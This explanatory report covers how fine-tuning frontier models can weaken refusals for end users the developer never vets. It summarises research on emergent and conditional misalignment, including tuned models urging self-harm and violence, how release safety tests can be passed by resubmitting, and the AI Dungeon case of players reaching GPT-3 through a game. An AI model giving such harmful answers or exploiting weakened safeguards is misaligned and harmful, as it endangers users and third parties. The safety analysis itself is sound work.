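# End users of products built on fine-tuned frontier models: what happens when only the customer is vetted

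## Why does vetting a company not cover the people who use its product?

A few companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, and sell access to them. Other firms build products on these models, such as a bank's help desk, a tutoring app or a clinic's booking assistant, so many people use the models without dealing with their developers. A firm can adapt a model to its work by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can also make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and some developers deliberately make versions that refuse fewer of them, for firms with a professional need. Developers therefore check certain firms before granting access, but they do not usually check the people who later use those firms' products, who may be talking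 to the same weakened model.

### Who has a contract with whom

The chain has at least three parties. The model developer trains the model and sells access to it. The customer is the company that the developer has approved and that builds a product on the model. The end user is the person who uses that product. Often there is also a cloud host between the developer and the customer, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which runs the model on its own computers and bills the customer. Google is both a developer and a host, and it hosts other developers' models as well as its own.

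A customer that buys directly from a model developer signs only with the developer, while one that buys through a cloud host deals with both companies. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that uses Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through Amazon or Google still has an agreement with Anthropic, but it pays the host and must also follow the host's policies. *Claude 3 Haiku*, a product page from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes that model as a third-party product whose charges appear on the customer's bill under the model provider's name. Anthropic also tells customers that it has no technical access to what they put into or get out of Claude on these clouds, except for certain designated models whose traffic it may keep and review.

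The end user signs none of these agreements and has at most accepted the customer's terms of service. If she has a ChatGPT account, she also has a contract with OpenAI, but it does not cover what she types into another company's product.

### What the developer checks, and what fine-tuning changes

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful. Its tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights (the numbers that determine its output) as its grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so fine-tuning, which changes the weights, can also change how readily it refuses.

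According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer uploads a file of example prompts, each with the answer it wants, and OpenAI adjusts the model's weights to produce similar answers. The minimum is ten examples, but OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones and reports improvements with 50 to 100. Google Cloud describes the result as a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original. According to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), each customer who tuned that model also got a separate copy that nobody else could access. One customer's tuning therefore does not change the model that others use, and safety tests on the public model do not settle how the customer's copy behaves.

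Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second method, for models that reason at length before answering. The customer supplies a grader, which can be code or another language model, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well, so here too the customer decides what a good answer is.

Vetting means checking a customer's identity, purpose and safeguards before granting access. How thorough it is depends heavily on the route. In Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the learner signs in with a personal Google account, turns on billing, and fine-tunes Gemini 3.5 Flash on up to 1,000 examples in about 45 minutes. No step requires the learner to explain what the tuned model is for. Microsoft, by contrast, offers reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-5 by invitation only, and customers must go through their Microsoft account team.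 A "vetted customer" can therefore be anyone from a person with a working credit card to a company that staff at the developer or host have approved by name.

Even when a developer vets carefully, it learns about one company on one date, but the model then answers anyone who uses the product for as long as the product runs. Vetting can still protect end users indirectly, in the way that a drug wholesaler protects patients by selling only to licensed pharmacies. That arrangement works because the pharmacist checks prescriptions. If the customer has no equivalent check, the developer learns very little about who is using the product by approving the company. Most of the proposed remedies depend on whether customers have such checks.

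### Three kinds of exposure

A fine-tuned model can harm end users who aren't looking for harmful output. Someone may ask an ordinary question in good faith and get an answer that the original model would have withheld or softened, such as a dangerous dose, or encouragement of suicide after they have mentioned it.

An end user can also exploit the weakened model. For example, someone who wants instructions for making a poison, which other chatbots refuse to give, may discover that a particular product will provide them. He may use the product only to reach the model behind it.

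The person he poisons has never used the product, agreed to its terms or seen its warnings. She has no contract with anyone in the chain, and she may never learn that an AI model played a part.

Good-faith use and deliberate misuse need different safeguards. A filter that looks for malicious requests will let through an innocent question that gets a lethal answer. Identity checks on end users might deter a poisoner but would not improve the model's replies. Vetting the customer helps most with good-faith use, since the model's developer can ask whether the customer has tested its tuned model on the questions users are likely to ask. It helps against deliberate misuse only to the extent that the customer controls who uses the product and what they do with it.

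Few public incidents involve a model known to be fine-tuned. Customers also steer models by prompting, which means placing written instructions ahead of each conversation without changing the model's weights. An outsider who sees a harmful answer usually cannot tell whether the customer fine-tuned the model, prompted it, or did neither.

### How a customer comes to hold a model that refuses less

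The most open route has been self-serve fine-tuning, where the customer uploads its examples and starts the training job without dealing with the developer's staff. OpenAI launched such a service for its GPT-3.5 model in August 2023, and by its count, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. It is now closing the service in stages. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning have been unable to start. On 2 July 2026 OpenAI also cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to create new training jobs. In an email quoted by the software company Tessl, OpenAI told developers it was closing the service because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones.

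Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires the base model the customer started from. On OpenAI's own service, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs, and their tuned versions shut down with them. OpenAI says it may offer some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an end date of 23 October 2026 for several other tuned models.

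Microsoft hosts the same models and is keeping the tuned ones available for longer. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on the company's blog, reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (word fragments) through tuned versions of those two models. At the time, Microsoft promised to run them until 31 March 2027, but it later extended this to 1 October 2027, a year after the base models' retirement date. Existing customers can keep training new versions until at least April 2027.

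| Base model | Tuned versions end at OpenAI | Tuned versions end at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |

A product built on a fine-tuned OpenAI model can stay open to the public on a cloud host for most of 2027, after OpenAI has left the fine-tuning business.

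Google is moving in the opposite direction. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list general availability of supervised fine-tuning for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Between those dates, Google added global serving and reserved capacity for tuned models, both meant for high-traffic customers. Its announcements of the four stronger Gemini 4 models that autumn did not mention a tuning option.

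AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's Llama models and, in one US region, a single Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku. AWS retired Claude 3 Haiku in that region on 10 September 2026, so the list no longer includes a working Claude model. According to AWS, requests to a retired model, including tuned copies, fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider. Anthropic's terms still say it "may offer" fine-tuning. Amazon advertises access to reinforcement fine-tuning, which it offers on Nova 2, for "any developer at any organization".

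Another route is custom training, in which the developer's own staff build a model with the customer. OpenAI expanded its programme for this in April 2024 (*Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*, 2024). The 2026 timetable concerns the self-serve platform and does not settle whether OpenAI still takes on such projects. The developer has far more contact with a custom-training customer than with one that uploads a file, but it knows no more about the customer's end users.

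Finally, a developer can loosen the model itself by deliberately making a version, called a permissive variant, that refuses less in some field for approved customers. The variants available in late 2026 are mainly for defensive cybersecurity. Google Cloud admits customers to its Gemini 4 variants through an allowlist and also carries Anthropic's verification programme for Claude.

The models that an ordinary company can fine-tune in December 2026 are smaller or older than the best ones on sale. That reduces some risks more than others. A would-be attacker who needs rare expertise gains less from a weakened GPT-4.1 than from a weakened Gemini 4, and for him the permissive variants matter more. A patient who asks about a dose is no safer, since an older model can state a wrong number just as fluently.

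### An invented example

Suppose a health company has run a telephone advice line for years and kept the transcripts. It applies to a model developer for fine-tuning access. The developer confirms that the business is genuine, that its purpose is medical, and that it has promised to display a disclaimer and an emergency number. The company then fine-tunes a model on its transcripts, in which nurses almost never refuse to answer a question because the callers were nearly always patients. It puts the model on its website, where anyone can use it, and the service soon handles 100,000 conversations a day.

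A company that wanted to start fine-tuning in December 2026 could not use OpenAI, which no longer accepts new fine-tuning customers. It could fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google, quite possibly with less scrutiny than the example assumes.

All three kinds of exposure can arise on the same afternoon. A father asks how much fever medicine to give a small child and gets the adult dose. A man asks which heart drug would be hardest to detect after a death, and the model answers as frankly as a nurse would answer a worried patient. He means to kill his wife, who has never heard of the service. The father and the husband have accepted the company's terms, and the company has a contract with the developer, but the wife has no agreement with anyone.

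The volume of conversations matters as much as the chain. At 100,000 conversations a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means ten serious failures a day, or about 3,650 a year. Even at one in a million, the company has a serious failure roughly every ten days. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a service like this one. But they indicate how little a developer could learn from trying the product out beforehand. With a failure rate of one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical conversations would find no failures about nine times in ten.

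## How far does fine-tuning weaken refusals, and do checks before release catch it?

The invented health company uploaded a harmless file of nurses answering patients. Training on a file like that can still make a model more likely to help someone poison another person. Researchers have documented this side effect since 2023, but later experiments have produced results that differ in size and sometimes in direction. That makes it hard to design a test that tuned models should have to pass before public release.

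### Why harmless examples can erode refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the aim of fine-tuning roughly like this:

minimise Σ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the model's original weights and Δθ is the change that training makes to them. For each example i in the file, sᵢ is the customer's standing instruction, uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the answer the customer wants. The term −log p is small when the model gives that answer a high probability and large when the probability is low, so training adjusts Δθ to make the sum over all examples as small as possible.

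Every term in the sum comes from the customer's file. If the file contains no refusals, the sum stays the same when the model gets worse at refusing, and nothing in the procedure corrects the decline. The health company's transcripts contain almost no refusals.

This explains why nothing protects refusals during training, but not why they weaken, since the weights could change without affecting them. Qi and colleagues suggest two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. The other is a tension between helpfulness and caution, in which thousands of examples of compliance push the model towards complying in general. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises work on a "safe basin", a region of possible weight settings in which a model keeps its safe behaviour. Training for a business task can move the weights out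 of that region. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead attributes the weakening to harmless fine-tuning disrupting an internal mechanism that routes harmful requests towards a refusal, which would also explain why refusals can recover.

These explanations still compete, but one experiment helps narrow them down. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) had a small open model from Meta, Llama-3.2-1B, write its own answers to the questions in two public training sets, then trained it on those answers. It became much less harmful than the same model trained on human-written answers to the same questions, and on one of the two sets it was briefly safer than before any training. Training therefore does little damage by itself. Most of the damage comes from answers that differ, in content or format, from what the model would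 have written. This is a problem for businesses, because they usually pay for fine-tuning to get answers that the model does not already give.

### The first measurements

Most of the paper by Qi and colleagues concerns deliberate attacks, but its last experiment imitates a customer with no bad intent. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers. They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, and also trained Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. They made one pass through the data for each model.

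The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's lists of prohibited uses, and put them all to each model before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that got a 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
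| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's starting rate differs between data sets because each data set came with its own system prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 18 fully harmful replies in 330 to about 105 after training on Alpaca. Refusals weakened consistently more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and on all the data sets.

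Qi and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data. With 250 examples, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8%, down from 31.8% without them. The rate was 19.7% with 500 examples and 22.1% with 1,000, so adding more stopped helping. Even the lowest of these rates was more than three times that of the untuned model.

### What newer models show

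GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 are now several generations old. Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B and the open model Mistral-7B. They again used Alpaca and Dolly, with the safety-related questions removed. They then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The harmfulness score, which is the share of requests a model fulfils, rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset.

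The result was the opposite for GPT-4o-mini, which Fraser and colleagues tuned through OpenAI's service in mid-2025. On average, the tuned versions fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original. Fraser and colleagues took this as a sign that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service since 2023, but they could not separate the effect of those safeguards from the effect of the training. This is the most reassuring result in the literature because the service is closer to what real customers used than a model on a researcher's own machine. However, a count of refusals would not show that, among the few hateful requests the tuned versions did answer, some replies were nastier than anything from the original model, including a threat to kill someone for voting.

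In a follow-up from the same institute, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier experiments had trained models with arbitrary settings, whereas a real company would keep the version that does its job best. They tuned two Llama models and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family on five harmless data sets, choosing settings by accuracy on the task. They then asked the tuned models 1,840 unsafe questions and used Llama Guard, a Meta program that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the replies.

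Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell back. The two larger models ended roughly where they had started. Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.1% harmful replies to 6.9% after training on school mathematics, and to 3.6% after training on science questions. Qwen-3-4B fell from 27% to 8.5% after training on the mathematics data. Only the smallest model, with one billion weights, got worse on average.

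Some of the alarming numbers were artefacts. After Qwen-3-4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, its measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found that the model had learned to answer with a single letter, even when asked about violence. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless letters as unsafe. The model had lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault but a different one from giving harmful answers.

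The choice of question set could reverse the conclusion. The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics problems looked much safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of questions with clearly harmful intent. This may be why *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper that proposes a protective training method, reports substantial safety loss after training the same model on the same problems.

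Nobody can tell from a harmless training file whether the tuned model will refuse less, and a measurement may give different results depending on the questions. The evidence no longer supports the simple claim that fine-tuning strips out refusals. Protective methods can reduce accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which pulls the weight changes back towards a direction associated with safe behaviour. On the science data, the safest version of the smallest Llama model got 46.3% of answers right, against 55.4% with ordinary fine-tuning. A company that tunes a model to improve its accuracy has little incentive to accept that loss unless someone requires it.

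These experiments used open models and older OpenAI models, so a new customer can't tell from them how fine-tuning would affect Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google was offering for fine-tuning in December 2026.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Weakened refusals matter only when somebody asks for something harmful. But in emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts giving harmful or hostile answers to questions that are unrelated to the training and do not ask for harm.

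Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o gave harmful answers after they trained it on programming tasks whose solutions contained security holes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. The rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

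Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a much larger replication, with more than a million replies. They had models finish neutral half-sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, wrote about ending the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. In GPT-4o, training on insecure code raised the rate of deceptive answers by 23.1 percentage points and the rate of misaligned answers on the half-sentences by 13.4 points.

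Among 12 open models, however, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. Susceptibility rose with size across the group (a correlation of 0.67). Tests on small models, which are cheaper to study, may therefore understate the risk in the large ones that companies buy.

In most cases the model learned its task before it became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment entirely in five of the seven runs where it occurred, while the model kept at least 90% of what it had learned about the task. In one DeepSeek run, the last safe point to stop was step 8 of 40, a fifth of the way through a single pass over the data. Customers of hosted services can rarely stop that early. OpenAI saves copies of the model only at the ends of the last three passes, and its guide recommends them mainly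 for avoiding overfitting. Customers can instead lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment). With GPT-4o, cutting it to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

The phenomenon may not be robust. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced it but found it very sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the replies. When the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

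Domingues and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in models trained on good answers, which is the most useful result for a business with benign training data. They trained eight open models on 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment and, for 12 of these, also on a matched set with the same prompts and good answers. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the subject of the training. They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single score may not show which kind of harm a product's users would face.

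Clean data thus seem to carry little risk of emergent misalignment, even where they weaken refusals. The health company's risk comes from bad entries in its transcripts. If some nurses regularly gave wrong advice, the company would unknowingly train its model on it.

### One data set, many models

A release test examines one tuned model, usually once. Fraser and colleagues measured how much the result depends on chance. They trained each combination of model and data five times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets, among other things, the order in which a model sees its examples. They saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. Including the copies from the self-written answers, they had 150 checkpoints.

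Fine-tuning with the same data and settings gave noticeably different models. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled either 73% or 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 harmful answers on a 440-question test. If a developer had set its pass mark between those figures, it could have approved one customer's model and rejected another's, even though both customers used the same file and settings.

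Repeated tests of the same checkpoint also gave varying results, and the variation was greater after fine-tuning. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at 0.7 it often picks another. The tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. In one run, a Llama model criticized the user for requesting abuse aimed at Asian students, and in another it wrote the abuse. Customers normally choose the temperature themselves, so a model may pass testing at one setting and be released at another.

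Repeating the test several times, at the temperatures the product will use, would remove much of this luck. Training several versions would show how much results vary under the same training recipe, and the price is modest for a company. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $37.95 to tune GPT-4o-mini on almost 15,000 Dolly examples, so five versions would have cost about $190.

### What the developer or host checks before release

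OpenAI first screens the fine-tuning file automatically for examples that break its usage policies, and stops the job if there are too many. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that OpenAI's screening at the time caught none of 100 openly harmful examples, and that three publicly available moderation tools each flagged fewer than 30 of the 100 harmful answers. OpenAI has probably tightened its screening since. But better screening cannot do much about accidental weakening of refusals, because no single entry in a harmless file is objectionable. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* makes the same point about filters that look for toxic text.

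After training, OpenAI tests how the finished model behaves. The test has 13 categories:

- advice that breaks OpenAI's policies
- threatening harassment
- hate, and hate combined with threats
- sensitive data, and highly sensitive data
- instructions for illicit acts
- propaganda
- instructions for self-harm, and conversations in which the speaker expresses an intention to self-harm
- sexual content, and sexual content involving minors
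- violence

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. The customer can then change its data and train again. OpenAI's guide doesn't include the thresholds or the number of test questions, so a customer whose model passes doesn't learn by how much. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own tests to check that the model suits their purpose. It used to provide a tool for this, but made existing tests read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the tool to shut down on 30 November, so its remaining fine-tuning customers now need another way to run these tests.

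Microsoft, which will keep fine-tuning OpenAI's models after OpenAI stops, runs a similar sequence of checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes them for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. An automatic check first scans the training file for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer pays nothing. After training, a program holds simulated conversations with the model and scores its replies for the same four kinds of harm. A model that exceeds the permitted rate of harmful replies cannot be deployed. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft records only whether the model was deployable.

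Keeping only the verdict protects the customer's data, but after an accident the record will not show whether the model passed easily or barely. Microsoft's four categories are also narrower than OpenAI's 13. Microsoft has no separate category for illicit instructions, so a question about an undetectable poison would have to count as violence or go untested. Neither company lists deception, which increased most when Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code.

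The GPT-4o-mini result is evidence in favour of the checks, since the versions that OpenAI released were safer on average than the original. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service on files with deliberately bad examples, and could then query the resulting models. Either the models had passed the release test or OpenAI had not applied it to them.

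### Customers who say the checks are wrong

Some customers complain that the checks are too strict. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports that OpenAI refused a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, although GPT-3.5 had accepted the same file. The customer had run every entry through OpenAI's public moderation model on a very strict setting, and it flagged nothing. Another participant objected to spending time and money on a data set only to have OpenAI block it a month later.

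According to OpenAI's error message, which offers a partial explanation, a file may fail because its examples violate the usage policies or attempt to create outputs that do. A customer who checks entries one at a time might miss a pattern across the whole file. Outsiders cannot tell whether these files were harmless, since the customers did not publish them. But if the customer's account is right, OpenAI screened files for its newer models more strictly than files for GPT-3.5.

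The thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a failure at the later stage. A customer was training GPT-4.1 mini to turn requests for data analysis into a list of steps, and a model that used to pass now failed with the same data, seed and settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to keep this from happening again, and advised waiting a day or two before retrying.

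The reply suggests a fault in OpenAI's system more than bad luck. When a test fails harmless models, customers who can't tell a false alarm from a real one learn to resubmit until the model passes. Given the variation Fraser and colleagues found between seeds, a borderline model might pass on the second or third attempt without being any safer.

### Do the test questions resemble the users' questions?

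Even a perfectly consistent test can miss a fault if it uses the wrong questions. In a conditional misalignment experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The others were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

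The gap was wider when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% with a standing instruction to format its answers like code. Training on up to 10,000 further harmless examples made models appear aligned on the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers to code-like ones.

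Dubiński and colleagues used contaminated files, and most businesses will have cleaner ones. But the mechanism is a concern for any product, because users ask about the subjects in its training data. If the health company's transcripts contain bad advice about one group of drugs, a general safety test might never cover those drugs, but patients would ask about them every day.

Tests built for particular professions also find failures, though they are weaker evidence about fine-tuning itself. *TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on questions derived from American codes of ethics for doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Strong general models met basic expectations, but specialised ones often did not. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) reports that general models answered almost no plainly worded criminal requests about finance, while XuanYuan, a model built for finance, answered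 34.78% of the English ones on financial crime. The models compared also differ in size, age and original training, so specialisation may not be the cause.

Pairing each specialised model with its general counterpart is fairer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) did this for 14 medical models. Seven broke safety rules less often than their counterparts, and the average difference was too small to distinguish from chance. One family of medical models was consistently safer than its counterparts and three were worse. Medical training therefore doesn't reliably make a model safer or less safe, so a hospital can't assume a model is safe or unsafe because it is medical.

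A fixed test still has advantages. The customer cannot choose easy questions, every model is held to the same standard, and a large loss of refusals like GPT-3.5 Turbo's would show up at once. But the developer wrote the questions without knowing the product. The customer knows what its users ask, often from years of records, though it has a financial interest in passing. An outsider could write and grade questions on subjects the customer supplies. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft asks for this in its guide.

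### The invented example with refusal rates

Suppose 100 of the health company's 100,000 daily conversations contain a harmful request, such as the husband's question about a drug that would be hard to detect. If the model refuses 99% of these requests, it answers one a day. If fine-tuning has lowered the refusal rate to 80%, it answers 20 a day, or 7,300 a year instead of 365. These rates are all assumptions, but the fall to 80% is milder than the one Qi and colleagues measured in GPT-3.5 Turbo after training on Alpaca.

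Developers test with harmful requests instead of ordinary traffic because a sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations would contain only about one harmful request, too few to reveal much about refusals. In a test of 100 harmful requests, the model would answer about 20, up from one before fine-tuning.

Now suppose that the developer's test of illicit instructions has 100 questions, five of them about medicines. The tuned model refuses all 95 questions about burglary, fraud and so on, and answers one of the five about medicines. It scores 99% and passes. On the company's website, however, practically every harmful request concerns medicines. The model refuses 80% of these, and 20 people a day get an answer unless a filter on the live traffic stops it. A model that refuses 80% of such questions will refuse all five in the test about one time in three, and would then score 100%.

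The company could find the problem by testing the model on 100 harmful questions about medicines, written in the words its callers use. This test would not help the father, because a refusal rate doesn't measure wrong doses. The company would need a separate set of dosing questions to help him, with a pharmacist to mark the replies.

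## What happened when AI Dungeon gave the public a fine-tuned GPT-3?

In 2020 Latitude, a small company in Utah, gave the public access to a fine-tuned OpenAI model, with OpenAI's approval, through AI Dungeon. In this text adventure game, the player types what a character does and the model writes what happens next. In April 2021 OpenAI found that some players were using the game to produce sexual stories involving children. The argument over what to do about it lasted until August.

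No other public case matches the problem as closely, but it differs from the experiments on refusals in one respect. GPT-3 predated the training that makes models decline requests. It continued whatever text it received, so fine-tuning had no refusals to weaken. The safeguards were filters, separate programs that scan the text going in and out. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI made most of its customers use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. Latitude therefore had something close to what developers now sell as a permissive variant.

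### A fine-tuned model behind a public game

AI Dungeon started in December 2019 on GPT-2, an older model that anyone could download without OpenAI's permission. The magazine Utah Business reported 100,000 players in the first week and more than a million after six weeks. In mid-2020 OpenAI gave the game's developer, Latitude, early access to GPT-3, which OpenAI sold only as a service. OpenAI had promised to vet customers carefully to keep out bad actors, and it used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what GPT-3 could do.

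The evidence that Latitude fine-tuned GPT-3 comes from its co-founder, Nick Walton. In *Dragon Model Upgrade*, Latitude's announcement of the new version for paying subscribers, he described several weeks of work with OpenAI that included fine-tuning on data from the game. In a Twitter thread on 2 August, Walton (2020) added that Latitude had tuned the model on text adventures, blocked certain tokens (partly for safety), and passed it only about the last 1,000 tokens of each story. He was warning people not to judge GPT-3 by the game, and he had no obvious reason to invent the tuning.

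Players could begin an AI Dungeon game with any text, so a subscription was a cheap way to reach GPT-3 without applying to OpenAI. In the same thread, Walton disclosed an early attempt to stop this. When a player wrote a custom opening, Latitude had GPT-2 produce the first reply "to prevent backdoor access to the OpenAI API", the interface through which approved customers send requests to the model. A subscriber complained that he had paid for GPT-3 and that nobody had told him about the substitution.

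The measure can't have stopped anyone determined. By Walton's account, it affected very few requests and the rest of the game ran on GPT-3, so a player only had to take another turn. Players could also delete replies they disliked and steer the story elsewhere. The rule only set which model answered first and did not restrict what players asked for.

### More than a year of complaints

Players were the first to notice the problem. Within days of the launch, Walton acknowledged on the game's Reddit forum that several players had sent him examples that made them deeply uncomfortable. Wired found that in the early months players also posted warnings that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* dates the trouble from the arrival of GPT-3, but Wired's more detailed account places the first complaints in the GPT-2 period.

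Latitude's early remedies were simple word filters, including a "safe mode" that removed suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the model turned to euphemism. With safe mode off, the reporter from Utah Business began a story about a princess rescuing her kingdom, and it soon became extremely graphic. Walton told the magazine in February 2021 that Latitude was still looking for ways to constrain the model. He preferred helping players avoid what they didn't want to see to policing their stories. Staff did ban players when they learned that they had generated sexual content involving children.

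OpenAI says it learned of the stories in April 2021, when a new monitoring system detected them, and that it asked Latitude to act immediately. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, written later, says that early in 2021 Latitude noticed such stories among those players had published and approached OpenAI. Both accounts could be true, since the companies may have been looking at different stories. Either way, OpenAI took most of a year after GPT-3 entered the game to act on something players had been posting about since the game ran on GPT-2.

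That is a long time given how closely the two companies worked. In The NFX Podcast's *How AI Is Rewriting Video Games w/ Nick Walton*, a 2026 interview, Walton recalled that Latitude was, as far as he knew, the largest user of OpenAI's service for a good while. He also agreed with the interviewer that the companies had met two or three times a week. Those meetings were about improving the model. Players had also shared more than 70,000 scenarios in the game's public library, where anyone at OpenAI could have read them. OpenAI's vetting was meant to catch companies with bad intentions, which Latitude didn't have. A year later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) acknowledged that misuse through its service had often differed from the kinds it had feared most.

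### The filter of April 2021

OpenAI had strong leverage over Latitude as its only supplier of language models. According to Latitude, OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit depictions of the sexual exploitation of children, and Latitude agreed with the change. OpenAI then made Latitude choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and the violence that adventure games depend on. Latitude believed that OpenAI might otherwise shut it down. Utah Business, however, reports that the stories already broke OpenAI's terms, so it is unclear how explicit the rule was before April.

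Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April as a test, without telling players. Some of them began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of their stories and guessed at the reason. Latitude explained itself in a blog post the next day.

The filter flagged harmless text, including a mention of an eight-year-old laptop. In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said it had flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after a swear word, and had blocked a scene in which a mother hugged her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of material it should have blocked but had not.

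Players were angriest that people would read their stories. Latitude said its staff reviewed flagged text, including text from private stories. If the flag looked wrong, the reviewer would stop reading, but if it looked right, the reviewer might go through that player's other stories. Walton told Vice that this happened in very few cases.

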